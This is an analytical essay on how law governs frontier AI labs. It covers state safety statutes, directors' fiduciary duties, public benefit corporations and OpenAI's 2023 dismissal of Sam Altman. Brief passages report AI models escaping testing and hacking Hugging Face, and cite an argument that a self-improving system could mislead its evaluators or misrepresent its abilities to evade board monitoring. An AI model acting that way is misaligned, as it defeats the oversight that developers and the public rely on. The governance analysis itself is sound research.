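| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
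| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

New York opened its registration portal for developers in November 2026. A week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as the first such requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, since developers will sell the same models everywhere. That could change, because the Trump administration opposes such laws and a bipartisan House draft would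 override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported the draft in June.

Only the state attorney general can collect penalties under the New York act, which creates no right for private parties to sue. A stockholder would not need that right to bring a derivative suit, because the suit would rest on the directors' duty to the company. The statute would matter because it made the company's conduct illegal. Suppose a lab states in its framework that it will not release a model with a certain capability until the model's safeguards pass a test. If staff tell the board that the safeguards failed, they are also telling it that a release would break the law. Directors who ignored that report would be ignoring the kind of red flag that oversight cases have always covered.

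SB 53 also makes it harder for directors to claim they did not know about safety problems. Large developers must let safety staff report dangers and violations anonymously, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

No court has yet applied this theory to an AI lab, but a suit against Meta's directors relied on a similar one. Meta had promised the Federal Trade Commission in a binding 2012 order to protect users' privacy, and stockholders sought $8 billion, alleging that the directors had let the company break that promise. Shiman writes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the trial, which opened in July 2025, was perhaps the first in Delaware of an oversight claim against a public company's director. The defendants settled on the second day and later agreed to pay $190 million.

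### The four-month delay with and without a statute

Suppose the directors of the $500 billion company receive the reviewers' warning, record it in the minutes and vote to release the model at once. The disaster happens, the company loses $100 billion, and a stockholder brings a derivative suit with the minutes as the main evidence.

If no statute applies, the directors would probably win. They had a reporting system, since the warning reached them. They considered the warning by comparing the $4 billion cost of delay with an expected loss of $1 billion. A judge would more likely follow *Citigroup* than *Boeing* and treat the decision as a business risk that turned out badly. Boeing's directors had allegedly failed to examine the danger at all, and federal rules governed the aircraft. The $900 billion of harm to everyone else would not affect the result, because the directors owe their duty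 to the corporation. The stockholder's case would be much stronger if the report had never reached the board because the company had no procedure for sending it there.

Now suppose SB 53 applies, the company's framework forbids release until the safeguards pass, and the reviewers report that they have failed. Delaware law would not allow the board to release the model and pay the fine, even though the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.025% of what the delay would cost. The minutes would show that the directors knowingly broke the law, and neither the business judgment rule nor the charter clause would protect them. Most of the board would face a real threat of liability, so the stockholder could sue without asking for its consent. The stockholder would still have to prove that the missing safeguards caused the disaster. If no disaster followed, the company's loss might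 be little more than the fine and legal fees, and few stockholders would bother to sue.

The statute would probably have more effect before the vote, because lawyers who could approve a risky release as a business decision could not approve an illegal one. The statute would also protect directors who chose to wait. They could record the $3 billion loss candidly without risking a finding of bad faith, because keeping the company within the law is part of their duty.

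The company could still escape by rewriting its framework. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its own rules if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A rewrite a few days after a failed test would look suspicious, but a judge might accept it as a lawful business decision. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this light approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a first step that relies on companies to design their own risk management while public bodies check their claims.

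In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. SB 53 did not cover this serious incident because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

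### What companies tell investors about safety

Investors have a separate claim under federal securities law if a company misleads them about safety. They must generally show that an important statement was false or misleading, that the company knew this or was reckless, and that they lost money when the truth emerged. The claim belongs to the investors, so they can sue without first asking the board to, and the business judgment rule does not apply. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, can also bring charges. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive paid $1 million to settle the commission's charges that they had misled investors about the 737 MAX after the first crash.

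Fontenot, Broder and colleagues (2026) report in *Corporate Governance 2026* that AI developers already face claims that they misled investors about AI's capabilities and risks. They say directors are not normally personally liable unless they were directly involved. In a public share offering, however, buyers can sue directors over a material misstatement in the registration document without proving intent, and the directors must then show that they investigated with reasonable care. Anthropic's directors took on this risk when the company listed in November 2026.

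Courts usually dismiss claims over vague statements, such as "safety is our highest priority", because no reasonable investor would rely on them. But a promise not to release a certain kind of model without specified safeguards is specific enough to be proved false. Securities law therefore gives companies a reason to be vague about safety, even though the state statutes push them to be specific.

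In the worked example, if the company released the model against its own framework but announced that it had followed every step, investors could sue as soon as the truth lowered its share price, even without a disaster. If it disclosed the reviewers' objections and released the model anyway, most of the securities claim would disappear, but the public would face the same 1% risk.

### Whether liability makes labs more careful

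Directors can be held liable under the oversight duty for ignoring what they know, so knowing less could be safer for them. Matera's article in CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) explains that directors cannot consciously disregard a warning that never appears, and that holding them liable for failing to detect a risk would turn the duty into an ordinary negligence standard. Matera proposes that courts examine the monitoring itself, which would put directors at risk of liability if they never asked whether their system could find the danger. But a lab can run a respectable set of tests and still leave out those most likely to produce findings that would be expensive to address.

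Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability after the fact is not enough on its own to govern the most capable AI, and is "in certain respects perverse", because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check in advance that developers are investigating properly. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity that thorough documentation lowers responsible developers' legal exposure. Both can be right. Records help a lab's legal position if it acts on the warnings in them and hurt it if it releases the model anyway, so a lab that expects to release on schedule whatever the tests find has a reason to write less down.

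Advanced AI might also corrupt the information that reaches the board. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) argues that a self-improving system could influence its evaluators or misrepresent its abilities. The board would then have a monitoring system that satisfied a court and still missed the danger. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. These could make it harder for a lab to hide a breach of its framework, but they will check compliance with rules the lab wrote itself.

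## Public benefit corporations

Directors of an ordinary company risk losing the courts' protection if they write down that a four-month delay will cost stockholders $3 billion and that they accept the loss for the public's sake. Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form it introduced in 2013, remove most of that risk. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware PBCs, so their directors are allowed to put safety ahead of profit, though hardly anyone can force them to.

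### What the statute requires

A public benefit corporation can pay dividends and list its shares like any other company. Ordinary Delaware corporate law applies to it except where the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter (sections 361 to 368) changes the rules. Its charter must identify at least one specific public benefit, which can be almost any good effect, or reduction of a bad effect, on people other than the stockholders. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's good over the long term, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. A lab could claim to serve that purpose by holding back a dangerous model or by quickly releasing a model that helps doctors find cures.

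Section 365 requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. It does not rank or weight the three. In the worked example, the people who would bear $900 billion of the harm are among those affected, so the directors must consider their interests for their own sake. In an ordinary company, those interests count only to the extent that serving them helps stockholders.

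The same section protects directors who make these decisions. They satisfy their fiduciary duties if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock does not by itself count as a conflict. A director who owned 2% of the $500 billion company would lose $60 million if the delay cost the company $3 billion, but could normally still vote.

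A public benefit corporation must send its stockholders a statement at least once every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, then assesses the results. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require this.

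Stockholders vote on converting an ordinary company into a PBC or back. Delaware General Assembly's *HB 341* (2020) lowered the vote needed from two-thirds of the stock to a majority, though a charter can require a larger vote. It also ended appraisal rights in conversions to the PBC form, so objecting stockholders could no longer demand that the company buy them out at a price set by a judge. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2020) explains that the prospect of these payments had often deterred companies from converting.

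### Nonprofits and certified B Corps

A nonprofit has no owners and may not distribute its surplus to private individuals. Latsonas compares it to a cyclist who raises money for a library and may keep only enough to cover the costs of the trip. In a PBC, the cyclist has also promised the funders a profit. Delaware bars a nonprofit from merging with a PBC, which closes one route for turning a charity into an investor-owned company. A nonprofit can still control a PBC, as OpenAI's parent does.

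People also confuse PBCs with B Corps. As the Grunin Center for Law and Social Entrepreneurship explains, B Corp is a certification that the nonprofit B Lab awards to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. A company can have either the certification or the PBC legal form without the other.

The Grunin Center counts 41 states, plus the District of Columbia, with some version of the benefit corporation. Many of them require more of a company than Delaware does. Goodwin lists requirements for outside evaluations, a director or officer responsible for the public benefit, and annual public reports.

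### The first ruling

No court ruled on these sections for thirteen years, so it was uncertain how Delaware judges would read them (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). The first ruling came in July 2026, in a case about MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students.

In January 2025 MPower was about to break a loan condition that required it to hold $17 million in cash. Two lenders, which already owned about a quarter of its stock, offered $20 million. In return they wanted to convert nearly $109 million of debt into shares at little more than $2 each. A 2021 financing had valued the shares at $15.50. The deal would raise the lenders' stake to nearly 85%. Holders of more than half the stock wrote to the board to object and asked for a shareholder vote. A committee of three independent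 directors approved the deal without holding one.

Other stockholders sued, and Cook (2026) dismissed the case in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* The stockholders relied on the *Revlon* duty to get the best price when control of a company changes hands. Cook held that PBC directors owe no such duty, because they must balance price against other interests. To get past section 365, the stockholders had to allege facts suggesting that the committee was uninformed or conflicted, or had wasted the company's assets. They conceded that it had no conflict, and complained mainly that it should have searched harder for a better deal. That complaint concerned only the stockholders' money, one of the three interests directors must balance. When they later argued that the committee had not balanced anything, Cook replied that they could have demanded the company's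 records but had not.

Cook read the phrase about "ordinary, sound judgment" as the old test for waste, which a plaintiff meets only if the company received practically nothing for what it gave. He left open whether judges should look more closely at how a PBC's directors balance interests when control is at stake. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, conclude that section 365 works as a statutory business judgment rule.

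### A lawsuit because the board waited

Suppose the $500 billion company is a Delaware PBC whose charter commits it to developing AI safely. After reading the reviewers' report, the directors estimate that waiting will cost stockholders $3 billion and save everyone else an average of $9 billion. They vote to wait, and the minutes record all of this. At a PBC, such candid minutes are good evidence that the directors did the balancing the law requires.

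A stockholder who sued for the $3 billion would almost certainly lose. The directors were informed and had no conflict, and the delay was no more a waste than it would be at an ordinary company. Even if a judge thought they had struck the wrong balance, under section 365 the mistake would not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter said so. A charter clause that shields directors from damages for carelessness would therefore cover it.

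The public benefit corporation (PBC) form makes the most difference when a board is confident in its estimates. At an estimated risk of 1%, an ordinary board needs an honest belief in some further business advantage to justify a safety measure, whereas a PBC's board can simply record that the public stands to gain more than stockholders lose.

Section 365 mentions only directors, although officers make most release decisions. A chief executive who ordered the delay alone could cite section 362, which requires the whole company to be managed in a balanced way, but *Drakes Landing* did not address whether officers get the same protection as directors. A board vote on the delay would be safer.

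### A lawsuit because the board did not wait

Suppose the directors read the same report and release the model at once. According to the minutes, they considered the public, thought the reviewers too pessimistic, expected the model to speed up medical research, and feared that a less careful rival would win the customers. A stockholder who invested because of the company's mission sues the directors for neglecting it.

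The directors have the same protection as before. Suppose the reviewers had put the risk at 3.9%. The expected loss to the world would be $39 billion, compared with $4 billion from waiting, but a judge would not redo the calculation. The stockholder would have to show that the decision was uninformed or conflicted, or that no sensible person would have made it.

The suit would be stronger if the minutes showed that the directors had compared only the company's revenue with its own liability. On Cook's reasoning, a PBC's directors have to inform themselves about all three interests, and these directors would have left out two. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to record in their minutes that they considered each one. Following that advice would at least bring the reviewers' estimate of public harm to the directors' attention, but the board could record that it had considered the public and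 still release the model.

The charter clause would probably rule out damages, so the stockholder's main hope would be a court order stopping the release. Courts are slow, however. MPower's stockholders sued in August 2025 and asked the court to speed up the case. The court refused, and dismissed the suit almost a year later. In that time, an AI lab would have released the disputed model and perhaps its successor.

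### Who may sue

Under Section 367, stockholders can sue to enforce a PBC's duty to balance only if they together own at least 2% of its shares or, if the company is listed, the lesser of 2% and $2 million of stock. Derivative suits at ordinary Delaware corporations have no minimum holding, according to a casebook on H2O, an open textbook site.

At Anthropic's public offering price of $83 a share, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. A pension fund or a group of wealthy employees could easily meet that threshold. If the $500 billion company in the example were unlisted, its plaintiffs would need $10 billion of stock, 5,000 times as much. The threshold applies only to suits over how directors balance interests, so someone with ten shares could still sue them for disloyalty or for ignoring violations of a safety law.

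People who own no stock have no claim under these sections. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. The victims of a disaster could sue the company under ordinary accident law, but they could not sue its directors for failing to balance competing interests. Latsonas thinks Delaware's attorney general could in principle sue if OpenAI strayed from its purpose. However, sections 361 to 368 do not provide for such a suit, and the attorneys general who negotiated with OpenAI over its restructuring had leverage because it began as a charity.

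Outsiders who want the labs to slow down therefore have to use other laws. In November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in a California state court, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) describes a complaint based on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful business practices, and on public nuisance, an old claim for harm to a whole community. The complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. These claims do not depend on a company's legal form, and the defendants include ordinary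 corporations such as Meta.

The theory is ambitious, since the plaintiffs must persuade a judge to halt an industry that Congress has chosen not to regulate. If they won, the order would settle the question of the four-month delay for any board, because directors must obey a court order whatever it costs stockholders. A state government may be a more formidable opponent. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, writes that Florida's attorney general asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. A spokesperson said OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until it had added safeguards, although the judge had not ruled. Lawsuits can also discourage companies from slowing down. A separate suit accuses four AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow development.

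### Selling the company

In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter for about $44 billion to explain the PBC form. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, Gadinis said, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because the price was so far above their advisers' valuation.

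Gadinis slightly overstates the duty. An ordinary board can refuse an offer if it honestly expects the company to be worth more on its own, and Twitter's directors at first adopted a poison pill against Musk. But once their advisers valued the company below his offer, they could hardly make that argument honestly. They also could not cite harm to public debate, because stockholders who had taken cash would not suffer from it.

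The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) could take that harm into account. An ordinary board had to accept the higher of the two cash bids for the $500 billion lab, which was $510 billion. A PBC's board could accept $505 billion from the buyer who promised to finish the testing, because that would cost stockholders $5 billion but spare the public an average loss of $9 billion. It could also accept the $510 billion bid, as long as it considered the public's interests before deciding.

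Stockholders could still pursue the higher price. They vote on mergers, so they could reject the $505 billion bid, and a bidder the board had refused could campaign to replace the directors. PBC status would have given Twitter's board a lawful reason to turn Musk down, but it would not have stopped stockholders from replacing the directors.

### A shield or a brand

The Grunin Center suggests that judges may defer more to PBCs, which could shield them from lawsuits and from activists who object to social goals. *Drakes Landing* has since supported its point about lawsuits. Greg Curtis, who runs a nonprofit that owns most of the clothing company Patagonia, told Latsonas that the PBC form can slip into "greenwashing completely". He worries that managers can cite several aims at once, avoid real scrutiny, and then report on their own success.

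The MPower case supports Curtis too. The directors handed control to two lenders during a cash crisis, and the public benefit form protected them from stockholders who thought the price too low. They were not giving up profit to help students. The stockholders had to allege that the committee had not thought about students, so Cook could dismiss the case without any evidence that it had. Latsonas wrote a month later that Delaware courts had yet to define the balance. That overlooks the ruling but is still largely right, since Cook never had to weigh one interest against another.

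Ortutay names Warby Parker (eyewear), Lemonade (insurance) and Veeva Systems (software) as listed PBCs. Veeva listed as an ordinary company in 2013 and converted in 2021 with the required majority vote of its stock, so investors will sometimes accept the form. However, these companies are much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI, and none sells a product that could cause a catastrophe. Stockholders may have left such boards alone because the form protects directors, or because the boards never gave up enough money to be worth suing. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

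Investors take the form seriously. Ortutay reports that stockholders generally dislike it because it gives the board more power, and Axios expected that it could lead some of them to discount Anthropic's stock. Their concern makes sense, because a cautious board could use the form against them. But an ordinary company's board could usually find an honest business reason to delay a release too, so the form mostly gives a PBC's directors the freedom to be frank and to refuse a rich buyer. Directors who want to release a model can use the same protection.

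The best evidence for the view that benefit corporation status is branding comes from Elon Musk's AI lab, xAI. Musk set it up in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, where the law required a yearly outside assessment and a published report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites state records described by CNBC. xAI never published an impact report, according to a summary of CNBC's story on Dailymotion. A year after the change, Musk's lawyer was still calling xAI a public benefit corporation in court filings against OpenAI.

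Delaware's lighter rules would not have done more to keep xAI a public benefit corporation, since a majority vote is enough to drop that status. The board must propose the change before stockholders can vote on it, so directors who cared about the mission could refuse, but stockholders who wanted the change could then elect directors who would propose it.

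## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the firing of Sam Altman

A charity controls OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Unlike a public benefit corporation, a charity has no stockholders who can decide to drop its mission. In 2023 the charity's directors could overrule every investor in the business. That November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but agreed within five days to reinstate him.

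### A business under a charity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation whose purpose was to fund AI research for the public's benefit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that nonprofit directors, like other directors, have duties of care and loyalty, but owe them to the charity's purposes. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told a jury the same thing in May 2026, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He added that the board's job is to oversee the officers and that it may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Schizer was a paid witness for Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who had sued it for abandoning that mission, but this part of his testimony described ordinary nonprofit law.

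Donations could not pay for the computers that larger models required, so in 2019 OpenAI created for-profit subsidiaries under the nonprofit and gave investors and staff a share of the subsidiaries' future profits. It capped investors' profits at up to 100 times their investment. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

The profit caps did little to make investors patient. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, so a cap of 100 times that amount would have limited its profits only after they reached $1.3 trillion. An investor far below the cap loses as much from a delayed product as any stockholder would.

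Investors accepted that the mission came first. OpenAI's website advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", and the agreement for one subsidiary gave the nonprofit's purposes priority over maximising profits. Investors also had no claim on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Licences to AGI would benefit the nonprofit and the public.

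### What the board could do without investors' consent

The directors could dismiss the chief executive, hold back a model or turn down new money without asking any investor. Microsoft had no seat on the board. The directors chose their own successors, so nobody outside the board could vote them out.

Investors were also unlikely to win in court. According to the Harvard chapter, usually only a state attorney general or a fellow director can sue a nonprofit's directors for breach of duty, and Delaware does not allow even donors to sue. Investors could have sued over their contracts with the subsidiaries, but those contracts put the mission first.

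If this board had faced the four-month delay, the law would have given it more freedom to wait than it gives the directors of any company with stockholders. The $3 billion cost would have mattered mainly because the money could otherwise have funded the mission, while sparing the public an average loss of $9 billion would have served the mission directly. The directors could probably also have released the model without the delay, because courts usually defer to the honest judgment of nonprofit directors and an attorney general would seldom contest a product launch.

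By the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (president and chair) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist) were co-founders. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University. OpenAI (2023) stated that the independent directors held no equity. Three other directors had left earlier that year and the board had not replaced them, so four votes were enough for a majority.

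### From Friday to Wednesday

On Friday, November 17, Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race when Sutskever told him on a video call that he was fired and that the announcement was about to go out. 凤凰网's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese article, takes this account from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its ability to do its job, but it gave no example. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay on as president. Brockman quit the same day, and three senior researchers followed, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

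On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the dismissal was due to a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance or the company's financial, business or safety practices. Investors and executives were already pressing the directors to reverse their decision.

Talks over Altman's return failed on Sunday. Murati was working to bring him back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Just before midnight in California, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group.

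By Monday morning, hundreds of employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They said Microsoft had assured them of jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees, over 90%, eventually signed, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Murati signed first. Sutskever, who had told Altman on Friday that he was fired, also signed and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, as Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that Monday.

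Many signatories had a large sum at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, up from $29 billion in a sale earlier that year. Shares worth $1 million at the new price would have been worth about $340,000 at the old one, and little or nothing if the company collapsed. According to the Harvard chapter, outside investors were pulling out of the purchase and considering writing down the company's equity to zero.

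The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that OpenAI's directors met with Anthropic, a rival lab, to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" by the idea, and the merger did not happen.

Late on Tuesday, November 21, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Shear stepped down and Brockman came back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new members joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer seat, which it gave up in 2024 under antitrust scrutiny.

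Altman and Brockman still lost their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into the events. He rejoined the board in March 2024, after the investigation ended. In a message OpenAI published when he returned as CEO, he wrote that the company had not lost a single employee or customer.

### Whether safety was the reason

The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for a committee of the new board. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. In the summary that OpenAI released, they attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. They thought that the old board's public statement had given its reasons accurately and that the board had the discretion to dismiss Altman,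 but that his conduct did not require it.

These findings call for some caution. The committee's two members, Taylor and Summers, had joined the board in the deal that restored Altman, and the company had much to gain from closing the matter. OpenAI published only a summary of the report (OODA Loop, 2024). But Shear, whom the old board had chosen, had already written on November 20 that the directors did not remove Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. No former director has said that a particular model prompted the decision.

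In *Musk v. Altman*, which Musk lost in May 2026, the former directors' testimony concerned honesty and oversight. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. Toner said the firing had no single cause, and that one starting point was Sutskever's decision to confide in the directors. Sutskever confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. McCauley testified that the board doubted whether it could believe what Altman told it.

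Some of the disputed statements were about safety, though. The journalist Keach Hagey describes one in a book summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, which OpenAI was then preparing. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. Murati described another in her 2026 testimony, which Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury*. She said Altman told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and that she did not believe this was true. According to Hagey, Sutskever included this episode in the evidence he gave the directors in 2023.

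Altman disputes the charge of dishonesty. He told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Musk's lawyers also had an incentive to play the most damaging passages to the jury. But Murati, who was no partisan of Musk and had worked for Altman's return, still testified that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

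The review and the former directors agree that the board had lost trust in Altman, but they differ over how much this had to do with safety. The directors have the better argument. Safety was part of the reason trust mattered, although it was not what ended that trust, and the evidence does not support the popular story that the board fired Altman to stop a dangerous model. A board depends on its officers to tell it about a model's dangers. If directors cannot believe an assurance that a model passed its safety review, they cannot oversee safety, even when every model released so far has been harmless. Schizer, assuming that Musk's lawyers had their facts right, similarly said that a board could not accept a false statement about a safety review even if the model turned out to be safe. McCauley also expected the stakes for safety to "get a lot higher".

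### Formal and real authority

The board's difficulty fits a distinction that Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss has the right to choose a project and a subordinate can recommend one. The boss finds out which project is best with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. The boss imposes a choice when informed and otherwise accepts the subordinate's recommendation, as long as their interests are close enough for this to be better than doing nothing. The subordinate therefore makes the real decision with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

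Suppose the directors of an AI lab could check 20% of safety claims themselves, while the chief executive always knew the truth. The chief executive would then have real authority over the other 80% of safety decisions, even though the directors had formal authority over all of them. Directors can tolerate this while they believe the chief executive wants roughly what they want. Once they stop believing it, they have to find their own information, refuse recommendations they cannot check, or replace the chief executive, as OpenAI's directors did when they fired Altman.

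The directors then discovered a second gap, which the model leaves out because in it the boss's orders always take effect. They could appoint a chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for that person, and they could not run OpenAI's AI models without Microsoft's computers. Altman had told an interviewer months earlier that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. McCauley had thought the nonprofit was "structured to resist pressure from investors", and legally it was. The directors' right to dismiss Altman was never in serious doubt during the five days, and the lawyers who later examined it agreed that they had it.

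### Investors or employees

Early reports credited investors with the reversal. Fortune (2023) wrote a few days later that investors led by Microsoft had pushed for the new board and Altman's return. At the trial, one of Musk's lawyers, Marc Toberoff, called Nadella instrumental in both. ABC7 News reports that Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI while preparing to hire its staff if necessary. According to The American Bazaar, he testified that his remark that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them" was meant to reassure customers. But Courthouse News reports that he had also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. This gave Microsoft a competitive reason to make its job offers attractive.

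Investors' legal rights did not affect the outcome. Reuters reported on November 20 that some investors were taking advice on suing the board, but nobody sued before the matter was settled. The decisive threat was the staff's threat to leave. If Microsoft had hired only Altman, Brockman and a few researchers, the nonprofit would still have had its models, its customers and most of its people. Losing more than 700 of 770 employees would have left the directors with formal control of a company that could not operate.

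The staff's threat to leave was strong partly because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Without that offer, the leading researchers could still have found work within days, but they would have scattered among competitors, and support staff would have had fewer options. The offer let nearly everyone plan to leave together for the same employer and boss. The pending share sale also gave employees a financial reason to want the old management back. Investors therefore helped create the threat, although only employees could carry it out.

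The Harvard chapter calls Microsoft and the employees "superstakeholders", people who supply something a company cannot replace and who also own a stake in its profits. It argues that OpenAI had protected itself against stockholders but not against superstakeholders. The chapter presents this as a reconstruction of what may have happened, and the evidence on motive is mixed. The staff had money at risk, but many also admired Altman, knew almost nothing of the board's reasons and feared that their work would fall apart. Sutskever and Murati, the two signatories who knew most about the complaints, both gave this last reason. Sutskever testified that "the company would be destroyed" if he did not switch sides, according to CTech. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have disintegrated if she had not acted. Sutskever's stake was worth about $5 billion by November 2025, so he had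 a financial interest in the company's survival, but his account matches Murati's.

OpenAI's staff wrote in their letter that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That was defensible under the directors' duty, because a charity that exists to make AGI safe has no obligation to keep any particular business alive. But if the company had collapsed, its staff would have gone on developing AI at Microsoft, using OpenAI's models and Microsoft's computers, and the charity's directors would have had no say. The collapse would have ended the board's influence without slowing the technology much, so the directors had a good reason to compromise even if they cared nothing for investors.

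### What the board could have done differently

WilmerHale found that the directors had fired Altman on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. It also found that they had believed his dismissal would ease the company's management problems and had not expected it to cause upheaval.

The board's most visible mistake was failing to explain the firing. For five days, the only public account of Altman's conduct was a phrase about candour. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors, guessed that jealousy was involved, and thought the affair "amateur city". Meanwhile, McCauley testified, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were telephoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The directors had dozens of examples of the alleged conduct in Sutskever's 52-page memo. Hagey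 writes that they held back partly because much of the evidence came from Murati, whom they felt they could not expose. By Monday, Murati's name was first on the letter against them. Toner later said that Murati had been waiting to see which side would win without realising that her own support would decide it.

The directors also had a reason to hurry. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he learned of their plans. According to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*, Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition that he had considered removing Altman long before and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with him. After that long wait, the directors might have taken another few weeks to have an outside lawyer check the memo. An independent finding would have been much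 harder to dismiss as a coup, but the review would also have raised the chance of a leak.

Waiting for the share sale to close probably would not have helped much. Employees would have received some cash but kept most of their shares, and so most of their reason to worry.

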